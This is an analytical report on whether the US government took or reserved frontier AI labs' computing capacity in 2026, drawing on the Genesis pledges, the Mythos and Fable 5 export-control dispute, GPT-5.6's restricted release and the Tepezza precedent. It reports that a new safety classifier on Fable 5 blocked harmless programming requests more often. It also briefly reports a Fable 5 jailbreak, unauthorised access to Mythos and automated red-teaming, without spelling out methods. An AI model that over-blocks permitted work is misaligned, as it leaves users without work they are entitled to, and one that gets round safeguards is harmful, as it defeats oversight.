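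The first agreements came on 18 December. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Most of the companies that control frontier AI compute had therefore signed within a month, though Meta was not on the list. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and normally create no enforceable duties. The signatories had either answered a public request for expressions of interest or already had related projects with the department. The announcement gives no amount of compute for any of them.

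Officials announced two separate sums around a summit on 22 July 2026. The White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. More than 15 agencies would contribute research awards, data and facilities, and the Energy Department's own platform and supercomputers would supply much of the computing. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners outside the government. That total combined compute and credits with access to models, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding.

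On 8 October the White House announced a larger total, $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at $1 billion, AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million. The Chinese news report *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (凤凰网, 2026) lists pledges of $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. That leaves about $400 million for the other six partners. The October total may include some of the $800 million from July, so adding the two could count the same pledge twice.

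Chip makers pledged more than 60 per cent of the $2.4 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose own chatbots need the same chips that scientists would use, pledged about a fifth between them, and that share may not all be computing.

*Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) described the companies as donating the credits, but they also stood to gain from the programme. Large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner, and Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the 278 winning teams. Researchers who learn to work with a company's models or chips may also buy them later. Companies would therefore have had reason to contribute even without pressure from officials, though a press release would be unlikely to mention such pressure.

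By December the programme had launched hundreds of projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). That suggests plenty of demand for the credits, but it doesn't show how many chip-hours researchers have used.

### Why a pledge in dollars is not a number of chips

When a company pledges credits, it usually values them at its own list prices. Large customers tend to pay less, so $1 million in credits may cost the donor much less than $1 million in lost sales. The pledged total may also include software, support and staff time, which use few chips or none. Researchers may leave some of the credits unspent and use the rest over a period of years.

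A simple formula shows how much these unknowns matter. Let $V$ be the face value of a pledge, $c$ the share of it that pays for computing, $r$ the share of that computing which researchers actually use, $p$ the list price of one chip for one hour, and $T$ the number of years. The average number of chips in use, with 8,760 hours in a year, is

$$N = \frac{V \times c \times r}{p \times 8760 \times T}$$

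At an assumed list price of $4 per chip-hour, OpenAI's $200 million pledge would keep about 5,700 chips busy if all of it pays for computing and researchers use it within a year. That is roughly a third of one per cent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If half the pledge pays for computing, researchers use 60 per cent of that half, and the pledge runs for three years, it would keep about 570 chips busy. The price, shares and durations are assumptions, and the $200 million figure is equally consistent with both cases. If OpenAI gives access to its models instead of raw chip time, the number is probably lower still, because the price of a model's answers also has to cover research and profit.

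A donor may have spare capacity, so the number of donated chips in use may be larger than the number taken from commercial use. But when the October pledges came out, cloud capacity was scarce and expensive, and 凤凰网 noted that it was unclear how the companies would reserve the promised compute for researchers. Credits without a reservation cover the bill but do not guarantee that any chips will be available. Credits in dollars also buy less computing if prices rise, so a shortage could shrink the donation just when it would burden other users most.

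Amazon's offers to federal agencies show that credits can closely resemble ordinary sales incentives. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced up to $1 billion in Amazon credits for civilian agencies. GSA (2025) described part of them as savings on core cloud services. The discounts run until December 2028, and an Amazon executive said they had attracted new agency customers, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

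In mid-2026 Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to another $1 billion in credits, which an agency earns only by moving qualifying work onto Amazon's cloud. Much of that work may be databases and office systems that need no AI chips. The offer could still increase the government's use of Amazon's data centres by more than the credits cover, because agencies that move will pay for further services later. Amazon also has a smaller scheme for Genesis work, worth up to $50 million according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz.

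The pledges look smaller when spread over their terms. Nvidia's $1 billion, for example, covers five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*).

| Pledge | Face value | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for Genesis | $1 billion | Five years | $200 million |
| Amazon, for civilian agencies | Up to $1 billion | August 2025 to December 2028 | Up to about $290 million |
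| Amazon, for intelligence agencies | Up to $1 billion | Mid-2026 to October 2030 | Up to about $230 million |
| Amazon, for Genesis | Up to $50 million | Three years | Up to about $17 million |

### The June memorandum

The national security memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) has one provision directly about the supply of compute. It gives Trump's science adviser and budget director 90 days to draw up a roadmap so that all national security agencies have "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The memorandum also calls for new high-security AI data centres and a test range, if Congress provides the money, and sets up a strategic reserve of AI specialists outside government who could help when needed. It does not require companies to hand over commercial capacity, reserve it or give the government priority.

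A provision about control of AI systems comes closest to a priority agreement. Agencies must make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system on which the armed forces depend. After the February dispute with Anthropic, the obvious target is a supplier that switches off or restricts its model for its own reasons. But a lab also degrades its service when it slows answers or tightens usage limits at busy hours. If an agency used a model on the lab's shared servers under a contract with such a clause, the lab might have to protect that agency's service and make deeper cuts for everyone else, which would in effect give the agency priority.

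That reading is not very plausible for most of the work the memorandum covers, because classified systems run on separate networks where commercial customers don't compete for chips. It is more plausible for unclassified military work. The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier could therefore decide that it is safer to serve the government first at busy hours than to dispute the meaning of "degrade".

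### The Pentagon's agreements and the Accord

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements let the companies deploy AI on the department's classified networks for lawful operational purposes, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon wants the systems to help staff combine data, follow events and make decisions. A White House fact sheet confirms that there were eight agreements. Neither source mentions a number of chips, a reserved share of capacity or priority over other customers.

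The agreements determine which companies' products can run on the classified networks, but those networks still need hardware. In July, CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in accredited secure data centres. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that it would serve both intelligence and defence customers. While chips are scarce, CoreWeave can't rent the racks it installs in secure sites to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both its customers.

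The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no term on compute. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary safety commitments: internal controls on frontier models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Monitoring a model requires some inference, but a company uses that compute to check its own systems.

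Trump told reporters that day that he supported building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Faster construction would give the government and the companies more compute to share.

### What secrecy may hide

Public records show that the government has obtained compute by purchase and donation and plans to build more. They contain no documented case of reallocation. In most areas of policy, the lack of a documented case would be fairly strong evidence that none had occurred, but it is weaker evidence here because several of the documents most likely to mention one are secret.

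Government requests for compute could appear in documents that the public cannot see. The classified annex to the June memorandum was due within 90 days and was to cover "sensitive national security issues". In May, Anthropic and the government were completing a contract for the NSA's use of Anthropic's models. Officials told the Times about the contract's limits on Americans' data but not about capacity, and such a contract could easily give the agency priority access to a certain number of chips. The roadmap for computing access may also contain plans that go beyond new buildings. A rated order under the Defense Production Act for classified work would be part of a contract that is not public.

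Some requests may never reach a contract. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in August the agency's deputy director openly said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported a hidden effort by the same agency to slow the technology down. These cases show that an intelligence agency can deal with AI companies on important matters without the public knowing the details at the time, but both concerned models, so they are not evidence of a demand for chips.

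A small transfer of compute to the government would be much easier to keep secret than a large one. Only a few people at a lab and its cloud provider would need to know that an agency had priority access to a few hundred racks. Moving a tenth of a lab's capacity would involve many more people, including engineers without security clearances who would have to reschedule training runs. Publicly traded cloud providers might also have to tell investors if they lost significant revenue.

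## Press reports of government pressure on model releases

Many of the U.S. government's contracts with AI companies are secret, so the public learns about its dealings with them mostly from news reports citing unnamed officials. In 2026, such reports described several cases in which the government pressed a company to withdraw a model or offer it to fewer customers. Computing capacity was a reported reason in only one, the April dispute over Anthropic's Mythos.

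### Who said what about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, in early April. It offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find flaws in important software, and publicly named only 12 of them. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency was using the model, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The government therefore had some use of the model to protect, though nobody has published how much it was using the model in April.

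On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. This opposition is the best-supported part of the story, because an administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg the same night (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The official spoke anonymously and may also have been one of the Journal's sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

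The worry about compute is less well sourced. Lowenkron and Anderson attribute it to the Journal's unnamed sources, not to the official they cite. Summaries of the Journal's story also differ on how many people voiced it. Tangermann, in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, attributes it to one source. The Decoder says several officials, including the White House adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add more. Both summaries could be accurate if several officials held the general belief and one person connected it to Mythos.

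The general belief was roughly right, since Epoch AI's estimates put Anthropic's total compute below that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a lab's total compute is weak evidence of how much it has set aside for one model.

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, then told Axios that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in". A spokesperson's on-the-record statement deserves more weight than a second-hand concern from an anonymous source. Anthropic had a reason to sound confident, though, because it was considering a new fundraising round, partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, according to The Next Web. Needing more infrastructure doesn't contradict the statement, since a company can have enough chips for 70 more vetted organisations and far too few for a general release.

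Besides chips, officials had reason to worry about unauthorised access. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos, a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to the model. Bloomberg saw documents that supported this account. Each new organisation with access is another place where this could happen.

### What happened to the expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. That would bring the total to about 200 organisations, compared with 120 under the earlier plan. The company had worked on the expansion for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The announcement doesn't name the new members, so outsiders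 can't tell whether they include the 70 originally proposed.

If Anthropic had been ready to admit those 70 at the end of April, the objection cost them about five weeks.

The June expansion casts some doubt on the compute explanation. If 70 more users would have slowed down the government's work in April, 150 should have slowed it down in June, unless Anthropic had found more capacity. Anthropic agreed that spring to rent the Colossus 1 data centre, which may have provided it. The new members also had to meet security requirements first, so they probably did not all get access at once.

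The expansion also counts against the security explanation, since 150 organisations in 15 countries offer more chances for a leak than 70. But Anthropic does describe what had changed on security, namely the weeks of consultation and the entry requirements. It also says it still needed safeguards against misuse before it could offer a model like Mythos to everyone, and does not list chips among its needs. Security was therefore probably the more important reason for the objection, although the same officials may have had both worries and later dropped both.

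### How much of the compute story the Mythos case supports

The evidence from April is uneven across the four claims that each need their own proof:

- Power: officials objected without publicly citing any statute. A rated order under the Defense Production Act could have put the agencies' queries first without keeping anyone else out, but no report mentions one.
- Request: an official confirmed it, but the request was for Anthropic to leave out new customers. Nobody reported a demand for chips.
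- Transfer: no chips are known to have moved. If the Journal's sources were right, the government wanted to keep the service it already had, which requires the lab to leave capacity unshared but not to give any up.
- Product: Anthropic probably admitted new members later than it had planned.

Of the publicly known cases, Mythos comes closest to a government treating a lab's other customers as competitors for the same chips. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the company contradicted them.

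### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing members for defensive security work.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards, according to officials quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. A person familiar with Amazon's side said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily.

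They failed, and at 5.21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received an order under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but left its other models on.

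Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The government's letter did not contain details of the danger, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks Fable to read code and fix any flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and open process.

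A senior administration official gave a different account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official said the problem was that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by how it reacted when officials raised their concerns.

Independent specialists mostly sided with the company on the technical question. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also present. This makes the official reason look weak. If the government had a hidden reason, it was more likely its long quarrel with Anthropic, for which there is plenty of evidence, than a wish for the company's chips, for which there is none.

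The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that there were more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. He wrote in a post that the decision followed his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

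Anthropic changed Fable 5 slightly before releasing it again. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests that Fable 5 could not. This is firm evidence that government pressure changed what a frontier lab's customers could buy and how well it worked, but every document about the case concerns security.

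### The compute that Anthropic promised

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government several kinds of help with AI security, including "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research".

Anthropic's promised allocation is the most direct link in the public record between a dispute over a model and a lab's computing capacity. Anthropic did not present it as a condition for getting its models back, and described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. DW, summarising a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to measures that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Still, Anthropic had just lost its best product for 19 days and had good reason to be generous, so the promise could have been part of the bargain without being stated as a condition.

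Anthropic gave no figure for the allocation, but OpenAI's testing gives a sense of the possible scale. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards of its own new model. It measured those hours in Nvidia A100s, a 2020 chip with about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed. Spread over a month of 730 hours, that is

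$$\frac{700{,}000}{730} \approx 960 \text{ A100s} \approx 300 \text{ H100 equivalents}$$

A test programme of that size would use about one in 4,000 of the chips that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A programme ten times larger would use about one in 400. An allocation could therefore be significant to the government's testers without customers noticing any effect.

### The NSA loses part of its access

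The June order also hurt the government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5. Russia Herald's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a repost from the Russian state broadcaster RT, summarises a New York Times report that the agency was using the model to look for software weaknesses when it lost access. RT describes the whole agency as losing access, but DiMolfetta's "parts" is the safer description.

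The NSA's loss of access was probably a side effect of how Anthropic complied with the order. The order covered foreign nationals, few of whom work at the NSA, but Anthropic had switched the model off for all users. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, so the agency could presumably go back to it.

In April, officials reportedly feared that more customers would make Mythos less useful to the government. The order they issued in June left part of the NSA without the newest version for days or weeks. This is strong evidence against any theory that they issued the order to free up Anthropic's chips for government use.

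Outsiders could not easily agree on the cause of even this one event. Another outlet's headline for the same story, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), points to the Pentagon's dispute with the company rather than the White House's limits.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 customers

OpenAI had a much better relationship with the administration than Anthropic did, but it faced a similar restriction two weeks later. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the request was due to the model's "Mythos-like" capability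 and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general.

The limited release began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. The company publicly confirmed that it was acting at the government's request, but said this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and others who need them, and should not become the norm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, without any law authorizing them to do so.

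The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The company began the general release on 9 July, after what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, according to Quartz (2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding, which gave the company another reason to cooperate.

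Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Willison (2026) quoted on the day of the limited release, argued that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period, so even thirteen days can be expensive. Ball also argued that investors pay for huge data centres because they expect the whole world to buy AI services, and that they would not build them to serve the hundred or so companies that a government chooses to admit. If he is right, regular restrictions on releases would eventually leave less computing capacity for everyone, including the agencies. A two-week restriction is unlikely to have that effect, but investors were already reacting to the possibility of more. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new policy "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech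 allies*.

| Model | Restriction began | Who had access meanwhile | What eased it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Objection reported 29 April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more announced 2 June | Security; also compute, from unnamed sources |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Nobody | General access restored 1 July | Jailbreak |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Nobody outside government at first; more than 100 US organisations from 26 June | Export controls lifted 30 June | Misuse by foreign users |
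| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 customers | General release from 9 July | Security testing |

### Approval becomes routine

Access to Mythos 5 remained restricted after the export controls ended. In early July only a narrow set of American organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on whom to add. In September the model's successor was also available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Some of this caution is Anthropic's own, since the company had restricted its strongest security models before the government stepped in.

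But the company may no longer decide by itself who gets access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a July CNBC report in which two sources said that the government now had to approve the partners in both Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) reported that a new clearing house called Gold Eagle would make these decisions centrally. The White House described participation as voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework for these arrangements as of 13 October.

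An approval system like this could serve the purpose that officials reportedly had in April. Once servers reach a certain load, extra users slow the model for everyone, and limiting the number of customers can keep the load below that point. An agency could therefore keep a model fast for its own staff by approving few outsiders, without a contract for reserved capacity or a statutory order. No evidence shows that Gold Eagle works this way, though its unpublished rules would make it very hard to find out if it did.

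### Emil Michael's threat

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he handles relations with the labs. The Information reported the interview on 19 October in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

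Michael's example was the June order. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he said that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. This is compatible with the day of phone calls that Cai and Haslett describe if he was counting from the final refusal. The reported account does not include Anthropic's objection that the jailbreak was trivial.

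Michael was talking about cooperation on security and did not mention compute. An export control can't make a company supply anything, but it can make refusing very expensive, even if the reason for refusing has nothing to do with exports. If an official asked a lab for priority on its servers next month, the lab would remember how quickly Anthropic lost two products.

The June order became public because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials first called. If the company had agreed, customers might have seen only a short notice about a safety problem, and the government's role might have come out months later or never.

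### Why a delayed release reveals so little about its cause

A lab might offer a powerful new model to only 20 customers because it fears misuse, hasn't finished its tests, is short of chips, or has had some of the chips it was counting on claimed by an agency. Its announcement would be the same in each case.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the announcement alone settles nothing. For two rival causes $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

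$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is how many times more likely $A$ is than $B$ after seeing the evidence. The last fraction is how many times more likely that evidence is under $A$ than under $B$. If a narrow release is about equally likely under both causes, the fraction is close to 1, and the release should barely change an observer's beliefs. People who already suspected a government claim on compute will see the release as confirmation, but their confidence comes from that earlier suspicion.

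Details of the release can be much more informative. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI held back all of them, including Luna, the cheapest. A lab short of chips would more likely release the small model widely and ration the large one. If holding back all three is, say, four times as likely under a security review as under a chip shortage, an observer who began with even odds should end at four to one in favor of the review. OpenAI's public explanation also supports the security review.

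The same announcement included another limit, and this one was due to capacity. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of the model, on chips made by Cerebras, to a limited number of customers at first while it built up capacity. A customer who could get neither version in July would have been shut out for two unrelated reasons.

Fable 5's return is easy to misread in a similar way. Anthropic had just promised the government a "significant" amount of compute, so limits on the service could look like effects of that promise. A weaker model answered some requests because the new classifier had blocked them, not to save chips, though a lab might do the same thing for that reason. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they needed separate credits. Those restrictions could reflect a shortage or simply the pricing of an expensive model.

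When causes combine, as they reportedly did in April, it is more useful to ask whether the restriction would have gone ahead without a given cause than to ask which cause was real. If officials would have opposed adding the 70 new organisations on security grounds alone, their concern about compute made no difference, even if it was sincere.

### Records that would tell the causes apart

| Cause | What outsiders would expect to see | Record that would establish it |
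|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Limits on who may use the model, which end after vetting or new safeguards | The government's directive and the security report behind it |
| Unfinished safety tests | A broad release soon after the testers finish | Dated test plans and results |
| Shortage of chips | Limits on how much each customer may use, which ease when new capacity opens | The lab's capacity forecasts and usage logs from before the decision |
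| A government claim on chips | The same signs as a shortage, except that the government's own use holds steady or grows | A rated order or a contract that reserves capacity, and schedules that show whose work moved |

The Fable and GPT-5.6 cases fit the first two rows well. The June order dealt with nationality, which matters for misuse but not for server load. OpenAI's general release followed the government's tests and approval. The Mythos objection is harder to place, because the number of organisations is a poor measure of danger or load. One company that scans millions of lines of code all day can use more computing than 20 that try the model occasionally. If compute had been the main concern, capping each organisation's use would have dealt with it while letting all 70 in.

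The most useful records were written before anyone had to explain the decision in public. Comparing a lab's launch plans from the week before and the week after a government request would show how the plans changed, though perhaps not why. A contract could prove that an agency had reserved 500 racks, but not that this harmed any product. Connecting the reservation to a late launch would require the launch plans, the contract and the cloud provider's schedule.

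Outsiders can measure how fast a model answers, but this would reveal only a large transfer of compute. Suppose a government takes a tenth of a lab's racks and the same users share the rest. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack, if each rack was serving 700 users, the wait rises from about 1.22 to 1.26 seconds, which nobody would notice. If each was serving 1,000, it rises by 11 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.67 seconds. A careful tester could detect that increase but couldn't tell whether the cause was a transfer or a busy week.

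*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research institute GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 cases in which a model reached Europe later than the United States or not at all. The study tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or an unfinished product.

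Those judgements depend on comparing markets. If a model launches in New York and not in Paris, the cause is probably something that differs between the two places. But a US agency's claim on a lab's chips could delay a launch everywhere at once, leaving no gap between markets to find. The study also relied on public sources, so it would have missed or misclassified a secret cause. Its method would work better for a claim on one cloud provider's chips, because a model that runs on several providers' hardware might then slow down or disappear on only one of them.

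### Other claims that a government took a lab's compute

Apart from the Mythos dispute, no lab, official or news organisation appears to have publicly claimed that a company delayed or narrowed a product because a government took or reserved its computing capacity. Even the reports on Mythos describe a fear about the government's future access, rather than an effect that Anthropic's customers had already experienced.

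The companies' silence is some evidence that the government did not cause their slow service. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly criticised the government over the June restrictions on the same days that they complied with them. A lab willing to tell customers that the government had made it withdraw a model would presumably also be willing to blame the government for slow service, especially if it would otherwise be blamed itself.

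This evidence is limited for two reasons. A contract for classified work might forbid the company from mentioning the capacity it had reserved. Both companies were also exploring plans to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason not to tell investors that the government can use its legal powers to get capacity ahead of other customers. Those plans may eventually produce better evidence, since US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the main risks to their business.

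## What happened when governments redirected other resources

In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics, a Nasdaq-listed drug maker, told its investors that a government order had taken manufacturing capacity away from Tepezza, which had become its best-selling medicine within a year. Horizon did not own the factory that filled Tepezza's vials. The government sent its order to the factory's owner, and Horizon lost its place in the queue. A frontier lab could similarly lose racks if the government sent an order to its cloud provider.

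### How Tepezza lost its factory slots

Tepezza treats thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that makes the eyes bulge, causes double vision and can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in January 2020 and had approved no other drug for the disease. One contractor made the active substance, and another, Catalent, put it into vials. Catalent's customers reserve time on its production lines in periods called slots.

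In late 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Catalent prioritise certain COVID-19 vaccine work. Catalent then cancelled the December manufacturing slots for Horizon Therapeutics' drug Tepezza, which Horizon's annual report (2021) described as "previously guaranteed and contracted". S&P Global (2021) reports that the slots went to Moderna's vaccine. When the news broke, Fierce Pharma could not tell which vaccine had displaced Tepezza, because both Moderna and Johnson & Johnson had booked capacity at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana. It is also unclear who chose to displace Tepezza rather than another product on Catalent's lines.

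Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced the shortage on 17 December. That day it stopped new patients from starting treatment, to save the remaining vials for people already in treatment, and postponed two clinical trials. The vials ran out at the end of the month. Supply resumed about 15 weeks later, in mid-April 2021.

The gap was longer for some patients, who had to renew insurance approvals and book new infusions. About 2,000 people may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways.

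### What the interruption cost

Horizon's quarterly results show the size of the interruption. The figure for the third quarter of 2020 is the year's total minus the other three quarters.

| Period | Tepezza net sales |
|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | $165.9 million |
| July–September 2020 | About $287 million |
| October–December 2020 | $344 million |
| January–March 2021 | $2.1 million |
| April–June 2021 | $453.3 million |
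| July–December 2021 | About $603 million a quarter |

The $2.1 million was an accounting adjustment to the previous year's sales (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021), so Horizon sold no Tepezza in the first quarter of 2021. The order had also reduced sales slightly before the vials ran out. Horizon's chief executive, Tim Walbert, told analysts in February that with normal supply and stocks, sales would have grown by well over 30 per cent in the last quarter of 2020, instead of 20 per cent. That implies a shortfall of at least $29 million.

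If sales had stayed at their late-2020 level, Horizon Therapeutics would have sold about $688 million of Tepezza in the first half of 2021. It sold $455 million, but most of the missing $233 million was probably delayed rather than lost. Horizon's sales staff had kept promoting the drug while it was unavailable, and the company said that by February more patients were waiting to start treatment than doctors had treated in the previous quarter. Within about two weeks of the relaunch, half of the patients whose treatment had been interrupted had scheduled their next infusion. Sales for the whole of 2021 reached $1.66 billion, 103 per cent more than in 2020, according to Horizon's *2021 Annual Report*, so the yearly figures alone do not show that the product was unavailable for a quarter.

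The research delays lasted longer than the shortage. In December 2020, Horizon expected results from its trial in chronic thyroid eye disease in early 2022. By May 2021, it had told analysts to expect them in mid-2022 (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021), though factors other than supply may have added to the delay. An AI lab that cuts experiments to maintain service for its users could face a similar delay.

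### Why a lost month became a lost quarter

The government's order cost Horizon its December slots, and two other things made the gap so long.

In February 2020, Horizon forecast Tepezza sales of $30 million to $40 million for the year, and it sold $820 million. It met that demand until December, but had so few vials in reserve that it ran out two weeks after the announcement.

Horizon also needed FDA approval to sell the replacement supply, which came from a new process that yielded more vials from each slot. It had begun work on the process early in 2020, sped it up after the order, and sent the data to the FDA in January 2021. Catalent had apparently made some of the new supply by late February, but the FDA did not approve the process until March. Tepezza therefore came back mainly because Horizon got more vials from each slot, and there is no sign that the government returned the slots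 it had taken. Walbert also expected relief from a new high-speed line at Catalent, due to open in April, that would take over some of the vaccine work.

Horizon's account is credible, even though the company had an interest in blaming the government rather than its own forecasts. Misleading investors in an annual report is illegal, and a Catalent spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Pharma that the two companies were working to "alleviate scheduling issues". The order probably caused the shortage, and Horizon's low inventory probably made it much worse.

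The Tepezza case therefore passes all four tests that a claim about AI compute would have to pass, and named companies confirmed the important links within weeks.

### How officials weighed the side effects

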